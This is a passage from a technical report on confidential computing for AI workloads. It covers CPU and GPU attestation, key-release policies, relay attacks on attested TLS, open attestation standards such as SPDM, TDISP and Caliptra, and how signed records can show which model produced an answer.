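CENSUS found that the GPU's report doesn't cover the driver either, although it includes signed hashes of the GPU's VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads. The verifier uses the driver's version number only to find the right reference values. A malicious driver could pass on a valid GPU report while interfering with the exchange of session keys.

Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU. A report from Intel TDX contains a hash of the TDX module (Intel's software for isolating virtual machines), a hash of the CVM's initial firmware, and four registers, like those in a TPM, that the CVM extends as it starts. Like AMD's report, it also has a field that the CVM can fill with its own data. The registers reveal a changed driver only if the CVM measures or verifies its file system while starting.

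The lab also needs to know what the right hashes are. CENSUS rebuilt a CVM image and predicted the value of one register exactly, and a Google tool reproduced the hash of the initial firmware. But in April 2025 Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module from source, so CENSUS could not reproduce its hash.

Composite attestation checks the CPU's and the accelerator's reports together as evidence about one system. In the service that Intel (2026) describes, the CVM sends both reports to Intel. Intel verifies the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, and includes NVIDIA's signed verdict in its own signed token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

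### A key server with a written policy

Suppose the lab stores its encrypted weights with the operator and keeps the decryption key on its own key server. The server releases the key only if both reports satisfy a policy. For a machine with eight Blackwell GPUs, the policy might contain the rules below, which use version numbers from Intel's sample token.

| Rule | What it keeps out |
|---|---|
| Every GPU report contains the key server's latest nonce | Old GPU reports |
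| The CPU report's free field contains a hash of the same nonce and a new public key | Old CPU reports, and delivery of the key to another machine |
| The CVM is not in debug mode, and Intel lists the platform's firmware as up to date | CVMs that the host can inspect, and known flaws |
| The hashes of the TDX module, initial firmware and boot registers are on the lab's list | Altered operating systems and drivers |
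| NVIDIA's overall verdict is "true", for exactly eight GPUs with different identifiers | Fake, missing or duplicated GPUs |
| Every GPU has secure boot on and debugging off | GPUs in a developer's configuration |
| The driver is version 590.48.01 and the VBIOS is 97.00.D9.00.35 | Genuine releases that the lab hasn't approved |

The last rule matters because the verifier looks up reference values for whichever version the GPU reports, so an old release with a known flaw could match its own reference values. If seven GPUs have the approved VBIOS and one has an older release, NVIDIA's overall verdict could still be "true", but the lab's server would withhold the key.

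If every rule is met, the server encrypts the key with the public key from the CPU report, so the operator can relay the message but not read it.

Strict rules also cause outages. The lab has to add new hashes and version numbers to its policy before the operator installs an update, or the machine won't get its key at the next restart.

A report about the whole machine may still be too coarse to tell apart the programs running on it. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which many programs share one CVM. The CVM starts them after it has booted, so they all have the same launch measurements. A policy based only on those measurements would let any of them fetch the key to the weights. The company therefore gives each program an identity that depends on its code and start-up options, and releases the key only to a program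 with the approved combination.

### Two good reports from two machines

Even if the reports from a CPU and a GPU both pass, they don't prove that the two work together. Gu and colleagues list the GPU report's contents, and nothing in the list identifies the CVM using the GPU. Intel allows the GPU to be in a different server. An attacker could run the lab's software with an unprotected GPU and obtain a genuine report, with the right nonce, from a protected GPU elsewhere.

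The driver normally prevents a machine from presenting another machine's GPU report as its own. It sets up an encrypted session with a GPU and requests the report from that same GPU. The lab trusts the driver because the CPU's report covers it, so this protection fails if the CPU's report is forged. TEE.fail showed that an attacker who can forge CPU reports can also use a GPU report borrowed from another machine.

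### Diversion and relay attacks

The lab and its customers connect to the CVM over TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. A connection starts with a handshake, in which the client sends a random number and a key share, g^x, and the server replies with its own key share, g^y. Both can now calculate the secret g^xy, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two shares can't. The server then sends a certificate and signs the exchange with the matching private key. Both sides derive the keys for their later messages from the handshake.

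Attested TLS combines TLS, which shows who the server is, with attestation, which shows what it runs. It usually does this by putting something from the connection into the free field of the CPU's report. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which introduced Intel's RA-TLS, already warned that a compromised server could present evidence about a different machine.

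RA-TLS and a later proposal to the IETF both send the attestation evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, showed that this allows diversion attacks. The client can verify that it has reached a genuine machine with the right software, but not whose machine it is. An attacker can therefore pass the check after redirecting the client to a protected server in the attacker's own building.

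In a diversion attack, the connection still ends inside a protected machine, so the attacker needs another way to read the plaintext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore treats diversion as a threat only when the attacker can physically attack that machine.

In a relay attack, the client's connection ends at the attacker's computer, which needs no protection. The attacker obtains evidence from the genuine server and passes it to the client. The client accepts the evidence and sends its secrets to the attacker, who reads them and forwards them to the genuine server. The customer gets a correct answer, so they notice nothing.

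### Seven ways to bind a report to a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for relay attacks with ProVerif, a program that analyses protocols mathematically. ProVerif assumes that the attacker controls the network but can't break the encryption or signatures themselves, so any attack it finds comes from the protocol's design or from a key that the model lets the attacker have. The property to prove was:

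`client accepts (ev, x) and server issues (ev, y)  ⇒  x = y`

Here ev is the evidence, x is the client's secret for the connection, and y is the genuine server's. If the client and the genuine server used the same evidence, they must have the same secret. A relay violates this because the client shares its secret with the attacker instead of the server.

The researchers tested the property at three levels: the shared secret g^xy, the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and the key that encrypts its application data. Binding at a later level implies binding at the earlier ones. The application key matters most to the lab because it protects prompts and decryption keys.

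All seven methods tested attach the evidence during the handshake. The users in the table come from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an individual proposal to the IETF by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026).

| Value in the report's free field | Known users |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's earlier design |
| Separate attestation nonce | None listed |
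| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier draft of the IETF proposal |

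None of the seven binds the evidence to the application key. If the field contains only a random number from the client, an attacker can send that number to a genuine server, get fresh evidence containing it, and return that evidence to the client without stealing any key.

Adding the server's public key stops this version, because the attacker can't sign the handshake without the private key. But if the private key leaks, the attacker can choose a new key share, sign the handshake with the stolen key and attach genuine evidence for the matching public key. The evidence is valid, yet the attacker knows all the keys for the connection.

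The risk depends on how easily the private key can leak. The key is supposed to stay inside the CVM, and an attacker who could read all of the CVM's memory wouldn't need a relay. But a software bug might expose the key and little else, and some systems create the key outside the CVM and send it in. Sardar and colleagues also mention weak random numbers, citing a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make one instruction return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They don't link the flaw to a broken attested TLS system. Since ordinary TLS also fails when the server's key leaks, attestation bound only to that key adds much less protection than users might expect.

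### Which systems were affected

The researchers reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025, and the vulnerability received the number CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, from version 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors. The vulnerability's severity score is 7.5 out of 10.

Other projects followed over the summer. The Consortium's implementation was vulnerable too, and its maintainers archived it in July. The IETF proposal was withdrawn the next day. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast, and the company Privasys moved to a different design in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues considered Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable.

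Meta's system, Private Processing, handles AI requests for WhatsApp. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed it without finding the relay attack. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, points out that the review didn't use formal methods. That's a good argument for using them, since every message in a relay looks correct on its own.

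Some of the worst failures were simpler. One Cocos AI advisory, with a severity score of 9.1, concerns a verifier that could accept an AMD report whose free field was empty or missing, which meant the report was not bound to anything. A Contrast advisory, scored between 9 and 10, concerns automatically generated policies that failed to detect some substituted software images. Even with a perfect protocol, a lab could release its key to the wrong program if its policy had a similar flaw.

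Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for earlier attacks on AMD and Intel processors, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is less convincing than the attacks, because an attack can do harm without having a score. TEE.fail has none because the vendors exclude physical attacks from their promises.

### How to repair the binding

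Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, and that the hardware and remote attestation itself remain sound. Anjuna sells confidential computing software and has an interest in saying so, but the formal results support the distinction because they concern evidence that the server attaches during the handshake.

In post-handshake attestation, both sides first complete the handshake, then derive an extra value, called an exporter, from the secrets of that connection. The CVM includes this value in its report. A relay attacker has one connection to the client and another to the server, with different exporters, so a report from one connection is not valid on the other. This should stop the attack even if the server's private key has leaked.

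Attestation after the handshake adds a round trip, which is why Sardar preferred attestation during the handshake in a 2024 conference abstract. Sardar and colleagues now argue that long connections need repeated attestation, so a server has to support attestation after the handshake anyway. Sardar is an author of the competing post-handshake proposal and so isn't a neutral judge, but the ProVerif models are public, and several IETF participants have reproduced the attacks.

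*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, which needs no changes to existing applications or TLS software. A small program on the client holds back outgoing data until the server proves that its key share for this connection came from the protected machine. An attacker with a stolen private key would have to use a different key share, and the protected machine wouldn't attest to it. The researchers built TLSLatch for confidential virtual machines on processors from the Chinese company Hygon and didn't test it with a GPU.

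Binding evidence to the session doesn't stop every substitution. Gu, Chen and colleagues show that an attacker with the service's credentials can still substitute a genuine machine of their own if the client's policy accepts it and the attacker can read its plaintext. *TEE Anchor* proposes certificates that prove which organisation owns a machine. It argues that these would counter relays as well, because an attacker couldn't physically extract keys from a machine held by a trustworthy organisation. That addresses key theft by someone with physical access, but not the software bugs that Sardar and colleagues also consider.

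Releasing the key to the weights is less risky for the lab than serving customers. The key server encrypts its response to a public key that the CVM has just created and can discard after one use, so a stolen TLS key isn't enough to read it. Usually only the TLS connection protects customers' prompts, and the service may use the same TLS key for months, so customers benefit most from attestation bound to each connection.

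### The unverified fabric of a B300 server

When a model needs several GPUs, the lab also depends on the fabric, the network of links and switches between them. Hopper's eight-GPU mode gives one tenant the whole server, including the switches. A B300 server can divide its eight GPUs among several tenants in groups of one, two, four or eight, and the tenants share the switches. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the groups and the switches' routing tables.

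In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested this arrangement for Phala, a confidential computing company. A tenant could verify its confidential virtual machine (CVM), its GPUs' reports, and whether the fabric seemed healthy from inside the CVM. The tenant couldn't verify which Fabric Manager software the host was running, how the operator had configured it, or where the routing tables sent the tenant's traffic.

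In one test, two tenants ran at the same time with two GPUs each, and each tenant saw only its own GPUs. This shows that the separation works when the host is honest. But a malicious operator could install a modified Fabric Manager, and the tenant's attestation reports would look the same.

The harm may be limited, because the driver in the CVM reported that NVLink encryption was on. Misdirected traffic should be unreadable as long as only the tenant's GPUs hold the keys. But Yin and Wang didn't test a malicious host, and encryption wouldn't hide how much data the GPUs exchange or stop the operator from cutting a link. They suggest running Fabric Manager in a protected virtual machine that tenants can attest, and signing the routing tables. Until those changes are made, a lab that needs several B300 GPUs and distrusts the operator could ask for all eight so that no other tenant shares the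 switches, though the operator would still control the routing.

### When the chip maker is also the verifier

NVIDIA makes the GPUs, signs their certificates and runs three services, which appraise GPU reports, supply reference values and list revoked certificates. In RFC 9334's terms, it is the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier.

Using NVIDIA's online service to verify GPUs adds little in principle to the trust that the lab already places in NVIDIA, because a dishonest chip maker could certify a fake GPU and even an independent verifier would accept it. But an online service can fail in ways that a chip can't. An attacker who broke into the service and could sign verdicts might approve any machine without touching a GPU. NVIDIA can also see when customers check their GPUs, and it could stop a lab's machines from restarting by withholding verdicts or revoking certificates,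 by choice or under a government order.

Intel warns that its composite attestation service issues no token if NVIDIA's attestation service is down, and that a long delay can make the nonce expire. Intel's alternative is a local verifier, which checks the GPU report without NVIDIA's service but still gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

The lab can check CPU reports more independently by downloading Intel's certificates and revocation lists and doing the comparison itself. CENSUS recommends that clients always check the measurements and the free field themselves instead of relying on a service's verdict, partly because Intel can certify new attestation keys for a platform. For GPUs, the lab could run its own verifier and keep copies of the reference values it has approved, so that a later change to NVIDIA's lists wouldn't change the lab's policy without the lab noticing.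 It can't rely on saved copies of revocation data, because they would miss any keys NVIDIA has revoked since.

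## Which open standards connect the parts, and who writes them?

Verifying an H100 takes NVIDIA's certificates, NVIDIA's reference values and often NVIDIA's own verification service. A lab that also rents AMD GPUs and a cloud company's own chips would have to build a separate check for each. With open standards, one verifier could question every device in the same way and read the answers with the same software. Only the makers' keys and reference values would differ. Several organisations write these standards:

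| Job | Standard | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a device for its identity and measurements | SPDM | DMTF, an industry association for managing computer systems |
| Encrypt PCIe traffic | IDE | PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe |
| Let a CVM accept a device | TDISP | PCI-SIG |
| Format a report | EAT | IETF |
| Format reference values | CoRIM | IETF |
| Tie a report to a network connection | None yet | IETF's SEAT working group |
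| Build the root of trust | DICE and Caliptra | Trusted Computing Group (DICE); Open Compute Project and CHIPS Alliance (Caliptra) |

### Questioning a device

SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, defines messages between a requester, such as the host or the driver in a CVM, and a responder, here the accelerator. The messages are the same whether they travel over PCIe, a management bus or another connection. A full exchange has five steps:

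1. The two sides agree on a protocol version, list their capabilities and choose their cryptographic algorithms.
2. The requester fetches the device's certificate chain. A device can store up to eight chains for each signing algorithm, for instance one from its maker and one from its owner.
3. The requester sends a challenge with a nonce. The device signs the nonce together with the earlier messages. This proves that it holds the private key, and it exposes anyone who altered the list of algorithms to force a weak choice.
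4. The requester asks for measurements, and the device returns them with a signature.
5. The two sides agree on session keys and encrypt the messages that follow.

DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) shows how the last step works with ML-KEM, the post-quantum method that Caliptra also uses. The requester creates a temporary key pair and sends the public half, ek. The device picks a random number m and computes:

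`(K, c) = Encaps(ek, m)`

K is the shared secret, and c is a ciphertext from which only the holder of the private key matching ek can recover K. The device returns c, a signature over the conversation so far, and an authentication tag made with a key derived from K. The requester checks the signature, recovers K and checks the tag. An interposer could replace ek with its own key and learn K, but the device's signature would then cover the wrong ek and the requester would reject it.

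The first version of SPDM, from October 2019, supported only authentication and measurements. Version 1.1 added encrypted sessions in 2020. Since version 1.3, a device can notify the requester when a measurement changes, which helps because a chip's state can change just after it signs a report. Version 1.4 (May 2025) added post-quantum algorithms but no hybrid mode. A device that supports both ECDSA and ML-DSA can keep certificates for each, but two devices can't require both signatures in the same exchange.

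Older devices limit what a mixed fleet can do. According to DMTF's *DSP0274 SPDM Specification*, a device with a newer minor version can talk to an older one by using only the older version's functions, but this compatibility is optional. A chip limited to version 1.0 could report its measurements but couldn't set up an encrypted session.

SPDM is the most widely shared of these standards. Engineers from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google, Arm and Alibaba contributed to version 1.4, and companies can build on DMTF's open reference implementation, *libspdm*. In February 2026, ISO/IEC published SPDM as an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706, under the title *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

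But SPDM does not set policy, and device makers decide much of what a measurement describes. The same request to two accelerators could return a hash of start-up firmware from one and a hash of a settings file from the other. The lab would still need to know what each maker's measurements mean.

### Encrypting the link

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates PCIe traffic in hardware. Only the device and the root port, where the link enters the CPU, hold the keys. A PCIe switch or an interposer between them gets ciphertext, and the receiving end detects any change to it. The keys travel over an SPDM session, so the device has to authenticate itself first.

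The operator's Linux system could in principle install these keys, but the CVM would have no reason to trust them. Williams (2025) explains in *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* that a trusted component has to install them so that a CVM can later have the same component certify the device. On AMD's processors this component is firmware on a security coprocessor, while Intel and Arm use software in a protected mode of the CPU.

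The host still delivers the messages, because it controls the mailbox where the device receives them. Once the SPDM session exists, the host can block a message but can't read it or change it unnoticed.

IDE by itself defends against someone tapping the link. It doesn't give the GPU access to the CVM's private memory, so data would still go through the staging buffer.

### How a CVM accepts a device

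The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a CVM inspect a device and then give it access to private memory. As Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, explains, it combines IDE with an older method of dividing one device among several virtual machines. A device can therefore have several interfaces, each for a different virtual machine. AMD (2023) describes the four states of an interface:

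| State | What happens | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | The host can change any setting, and the device can't reach private memory | The host asks for a lock |
| Locked | The device blocks changes that affect security and transfers no data while the CVM inspects it | The CVM accepts the device |
| Run | The device can read and write the private memory that the CVM has opened to it, with its settings still locked | The host ends the assignment |
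| Error | The device has detected a threat to the CVM's data, such as a change to the addresses of its registers | The host returns the interface to the unlocked state |

Before an interface returns to the unlocked state, the device has to erase any private data that the CVM left on it.

During the locked state, the CVM checks the device's certificates and measurements, much as NVIDIA's verifier does now. The CVM also checks an interface report, which describes where the device's control registers should appear in memory. The hypervisor sets up these addresses and could put them in the wrong order, leave gaps or point some at a different device. Without the report, a CVM might write a secret to a device it had never checked.

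A malicious host might also wait for the CVM to finish its checks, then unlock the interface, change a setting and lock it again. To prevent this, the device issues a new nonce each time it locks, and the start command must contain that nonce. Cadence, which sells chip design and testing tools, includes a nonce mismatch among the errors that TDISP devices report.

Once the CVM accepts the device, AMD's processor records the CVM as the device's owner in a table that the hypervisor can't write to. When the device requests data, the processor applies the same ownership checks as it does to requests from the CVM's own software. However, the hypervisor can take the device away at any time without the CVM's consent, so TDISP doesn't guarantee availability either.

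### Which copies disappear

Without TDISP, software in the CVM has to encrypt the 32 MB weight matrix and copy it to the staging buffer before the GPU can fetch it. With TDISP, the GPU reads the matrix straight from private memory and writes its results there, and the hardware at each end of the link does the encryption. The weights must still be decrypted after they arrive from disk and then transferred over PCIe. A disk or network card without TDISP still uses shared memory.

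TDISP could also reduce what the host can observe. Several of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found in NVIDIA's driver came from queue positions and completion signals in shared memory. TDISP could close these leaks if NVIDIA moved those structures into private memory, but the standard doesn't move them automatically.

TDISP is an optional part of the PCIe specification. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that both the CPU and the GPU must support it, and that any PCIe switch between them must pass IDE traffic through. Intel has built its version, TDX Connect, into its Xeon 6 processors, but was still showing it as a preview at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2026.

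Much of the delay is in software. The first Linux support covered only link encryption, and only on AMD processors, with Intel and Arm to follow. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) lists four phases: encrypting the link, locking and accepting a device, opening private memory to it, and checking its certificates and measurements. AMD's patches for the second phase appeared in February 2026. *coco/TSM* (2026), a series of patches for Arm processors, goes further and gives a device access to private memory only after attestation succeeds. It was still a request for comments in April.

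A buyer could therefore have a CPU and a GPU whose data sheets both list TDISP support and still be unable to use it. Asking the provider for a demonstration on the exact combination of hardware, driver and operating system would be safer than relying on the data sheets.

### A common format for reports and reference values

SPDM collects evidence from a device inside the server. The lab is outside the server and needs the evidence, or a verdict on it, in a format its software can read. One such format is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF published as RFC 9711 in 2025. An EAT is a signed list of claims, with standard names for items such as the nonce, the device's identifier, its maker, its hardware model and whether debugging is on. A token can also contain a section for each component, so one token could describe a CPU and eight GPUs.

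If every provider used EAT, the lab could write its rule against debugging once. But most claims are optional, and a token that omits the debugging claim can still be valid, so each group of users has to agree on a profile that lists the required claims. The lab should reject any token that lacks a required claim.

*Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* describes the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which represents reference values and endorsements in CBOR, a compact binary format. The maker signs the manifest, and the verifier matches its entries to the device.

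Suppose one maker's GPU reports its start-up firmware in record 12, and another maker's NPU reports its start-up firmware in record 3. Each maker publishes a manifest with the model, record number and expected hash. The lab's verifier reads the model from the evidence, finds the matching manifest, checks its signature and compares the hashes. To add a third accelerator, the lab needs a new root key and manifest but doesn't need a new program.

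This works only if makers publish their values in the CoRIM format. NVIDIA, a large accelerator company, refers to CoRIM in its attestation documentation for network adapters, but it may not use the format for its GPUs.

Older formats will remain in use for years because chips already in service produce them. The IETF is therefore also working on a common wrapper for attestation messages. *RATS Conceptual Messages Wrapper*, a draft by Birkholz, Smith and colleagues (2025), addresses a gap in RFC 9334, which defines what the messages mean but not how to encode them. With a wrapper, a verifier can identify the format inside and pass the contents to the right software, but it still needs a separate reader for each old format.

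### Tying a report to a connection

The IETF has not yet finished a standard that binds attestation to TLS, despite the relay attacks on existing designs. Its Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is responsible for writing one. The group's charter, in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, limits it to TLS 1.3 and DTLS 1.3, the counterpart for connections without guaranteed delivery. The group may add extensions but can't change TLS's existing messages or how it derives keys. The charter also calls for formal analysis while the group writes the protocol, which could reveal a relay attack before companies deploy the protocol.

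In October 2026, the IETF listed only one document that the group had adopted, a draft of security goals and use cases. Seven related proposals were still drafts by individuals. They included rival designs for attestation during the handshake and after it, both updated in September, one day apart. A lab that needs attested connections now must choose a design without knowing which will become the standard.

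### One root of trust for many chip makers

Standard messages don't show whether the circuit that signs them is sound. Caliptra is an attempt to share the design of that circuit. It began at the Open Compute Project (OCP), where companies share designs for data-centre hardware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it there in October 2022, with early specifications.

Russinovich and Kelly, both of Microsoft, wrote at the time that development of the circuits and firmware would move to CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open-source chip design. OCP still publishes the main specifications, and CHIPS Alliance hosts the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Outsiders can join the weekly meetings and report flaws.

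Cloud companies have a strong reason to support a common design because they buy chips from many suppliers. After Caliptra's launch in 2022, the newsletter SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought. Menting (2025) argues in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* that an open design also gives cloud companies more control over the lowest layer of their machines, without the cost of building their own design or the friction that would cause with suppliers.

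Products have been slower to appear. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) celebrated partners' integration of Caliptra 1.x, but according to Menting, no vendor had announced a specific product line with Caliptra by December 2025. Menting considered Marvell and Nuvoton implied adopters and expected faster progress in 2026. NVIDIA, although a founder, still used a proprietary root of trust for each family of GPUs. Membership of the project is therefore poor evidence that a company's accelerators contain Caliptra, and a buyer would need to ask about the specific chip.

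The programme for the October 2026 OCP summit, which CHIPS Alliance (2026) published in August, included talks on Caliptra 2.2, whose hardware can receive firmware over USB. It also covered a plan to make Caliptra the only source of encryption keys for the other circuits in a chip, including those for IDE and main memory. Another talk was about renewing a chip's certificates, which are normally fixed after manufacture. Speakers came from Intel, Marvell, NXP and Samsung as well as the four founders. No session description named an accelerator on sale that contains Caliptra.

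The plan most relevant to a mixed fleet concerned device identities. Operators and their tenants may want to give a chip their own certificate in addition to the maker's. SPDM has supported installing certificates since version 1.2, but according to CHIPS Alliance it lacked standard ways to find a device's key pairs and to request a certificate with proof of which device holds the key, so companies had to write separate software for each vendor. The new specification ties each certificate request to the chip's identity and measured state. A lab could check a rented machine once, issue its own certificate and use it to recognise the machine later. The specification uses vendor-defined SPDM messages for now, and its developers expect the functions to become part of SPDM 1.5.

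### Firmware, storage and audits

Three related OCP and Caliptra projects handle tasks that the root of trust does not. OpenPRoT, which AMD leads, is open firmware that runs on top of Caliptra in servers and accelerators. Menting describes it as a root of trust for the whole platform.

L.O.C.K., short for Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key-management, protects drives that encrypt their own contents. Microsoft developed it with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, and it is part of Caliptra 2.1. According to CHIPS Alliance, it keeps the drive's encryption keys isolated in hardware and can produce signed evidence that the drive has erased its data. That evidence would help a lab that ends its contract check that no copy of its weights remains on the operator's drives. Samsung engineers planned to explain at the 2026 summit how L.O.C.K. could meet FIPS, the US government's requirements for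 cryptographic products, which suggests that certification was still in progress.

Under the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, an outside reviewer assesses the quality of a vendor's firmware, which a matching hash can't show, and issues a short report for the version reviewed. The Trusted Computing Group argues that this kind of arrangement makes economic sense because one trusted audit can serve every cloud customer and spread the cost among them.

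A proposal for the 2026 summit would extend S.A.F.E. to the individual packages in the firmware of a server's management controller. Each package would have its own entry in a public log that nobody can rewrite. An operator could then update one package without re-signing the entire image, and a verifier could see which package had changed.

The Trusted Computing Group's main contribution is older and more widely used. It publishes the DICE method that Caliptra follows and the TPM standard, which is also an international standard. The Confidential Computing Consortium, another Linux Foundation project, provides a common definition of confidential computing and supports open-source software. SEAT's charter requires it to work closely with the consortium's attestation group. Nertney and Mandakolathur overstate the consortium's role when they call it the "primary governing body" of confidential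 computing, because none of the standards in the table above comes from it.

### What a buyer can rely on

A lab with a mixed fleet can already reuse its SPDM software, its certificate checks and most of its policy logic. It still needs each maker's root keys and an explanation of each maker's measurements, and it has to read AMD's and Intel's CPU reports in their own formats. The links between accelerators are a larger gap because IDE and TDISP cover PCIe but not NVLink. A standard check of eight GPUs therefore provides little information about how they exchange data with one another.

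The lab could close part of this gap by writing contracts that require a minimum SPDM version and, for every firmware release, signed CoRIM manifests and an outside review. Large cloud companies can insist on such terms more easily than a single lab can, because chip makers depend on their orders.

Open designs help security only if someone examines them. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells software for finding flaws in chip designs, has released some details of its audit of Caliptra. Caliptra's developers publish security advisories and raise the firmware's security version number when a critical fix requires it. That number was 0 for every release on the project's compatibility list, from 1.0 to 2.0. Perhaps nobody had found a flaw that serious, or the developers saw no need to block old firmware while few chips were using it.

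Attested TLS offers clearer evidence that openness helps researchers find flaws. Sardar and colleagues could find the relay attacks because the drafts and much of the code were public. But with NVIDIA's GPUs, Gu and colleagues could not fully examine the path that carries the model weights because they ran into closed software.

Chip makers that share a design also share its flaws. A bug in Caliptra's ROM would affect every chip maker that had used that release, and nobody could patch the chips already sold. If a fleet used several different roots of trust that all responded to the same SPDM messages, such a bug would affect only some of its machines.

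## What can attestation prove about a model and its outputs?

Once the lab's checks succeed, its weights run on a machine that the operator can't read. The lab's customers may still want evidence about the lab itself, because they pay for a named model and the lab could save money by giving them something cheaper. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this, including using a smaller model at busy times, rounding weights to fewer bits, reducing the reasoning budget and reusing a cached answer to a similar question. If the lab does this only occasionally, customers can't tell from the text of the answers.

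Attestation can help, but a measurement shows only which bytes a machine loaded, so a model with a hidden backdoor can still match its reference value. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several things its protection doesn't cover, including vulnerable inference code, an application that logs its users' data, and a malicious machine image supplied by the model provider.

### Signed weights

Model signing links a hash of a model's weights to a name, and without that link the hash means little. In the OpenSSF Model Signing format, the publisher hashes every file of a model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which turns text into numbers), then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. NVIDIA signs the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way, so anyone who downloads one can check who published it and that nobody has changed it since.

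The signature doesn't show how the publisher trained the model or whether a particular server loaded it. Customers who use a model through an API never receive its files, so they need evidence from the server.

### A signed record of one answer

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that produces such evidence on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Software in the CVM hashes the inputs and outputs of a job and ties the hashes to the CPU's attestation report. For one answer, a record along these lines could be:

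`record = nonce || H(weights) || H(tokenizer) || H(request) || H(answer) || H(GPU report)`
`free field of the CPU report = H(record)`

The free field holds 512 bits, too few for all these hashes, so the software puts a hash of the record there and sends the record separately. The CPU's report already contains the code's hash.

Suppose a customer asks for a summary of a contract and gets the answer with its record and both reports. The customer then makes five checks:

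1. The CPU report's signature leads back to Intel's root key, and its free field matches the hash of the record.
2. The record contains the customer's own nonce.
3. The code hash belongs to a release that the customer or an auditor has examined, and the GPU's report passes its own check.
4. The weights and tokenizer hashes match the signed manifest of the model the customer paid for.
5. The customer hashes the request and the answer and gets the values in the record.

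If someone changes one word of the summary on the way, the fifth check fails.

The link between the code and the weights is the weakest. The CPU measures the image and signs the report, but it can't distinguish weights from other data. The software calculates the other hashes, so they are only as reliable as that software. If it hashed a large model and then loaded a small one, every signature would still be valid. Software that isn't malicious could still hash a file on the operator's disk and read it again later, after the operator had swapped it. Chantasantitam and colleagues avoid this by hashing data as it enters protected memory.

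*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a similar certificate, signed by a device's TPM, that also records how far the weights have been compressed and which version of the inference software ran. A TPM signs whatever hash the software gives it, so the claim about the model still depends on the software. The paper therefore overstates the TPM's role when it says its five checks establish provenance rooted in hardware.

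Hashing a large model takes time. In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, answering one prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model took 43 seconds with a proof and 15 seconds without. For a session of 50 prompts, the proof raised the total from 227 to 256 seconds. If a service hashed its weights once, when loading them, most of this delay would occur only at startup.

### What a cheating provider could still do

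| Cheat | What the customer would see |
|---|---|
| Load a smaller or compressed model | A different weights hash, if the customer knows the right one |
| Compress the weights after hashing them | A valid record, unless the code prevents it |
| Change the hidden system prompt | A valid record, if it covers only the customer's own text |
| Return a cached answer | A valid record with a fresh nonce, unless the code prevents it |
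| Forward the request to another company's model | A valid record, if the code allows outside connections |
| Generate ten answers and send the most convenient | One valid record out of ten |
| Sign with a key stolen from a genuine chip | A valid record of a run that never happened |

OpenGradient's *Private Inference* describes a service built to forward customers' requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Its enclave signs hashes of each request and answer. The signature shows that an answer passed through the enclave, but not which weights the model provider ran.

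Better records would stop some of these cheats. The software could record a hash of the system prompt and derive the model's random choices from the customer's nonce, so that running the same request ten times would give much the same answer. The customer still needs to know that the software does this, so someone has to read the code.

### Public logs of software releases

A customer who receives a code hash but can't get the code learns only whether the software has changed since the last attestation. If the company publishes the binary, researchers can confirm that it has the attested hash and reverse-engineer it. A reproducible build is better, because anyone can compile the source code and get the same file, so reviewers can read the source instead of reverse-engineering the binary.

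Users also need to know that they are connecting to the software that researchers examined. A company can add the hash of every release to a public, append-only log, and users' devices can refuse any server whose software hash isn't in the log. The company could still release malicious software, but it couldn't secretly run different software for one user, because the hash would have to appear in the log, where researchers could find it and ask for the code.

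Many such logs use a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs and then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. For four releases:

`root = H( H(H(a) || H(b)) || H(H(c) || H(d)) )`

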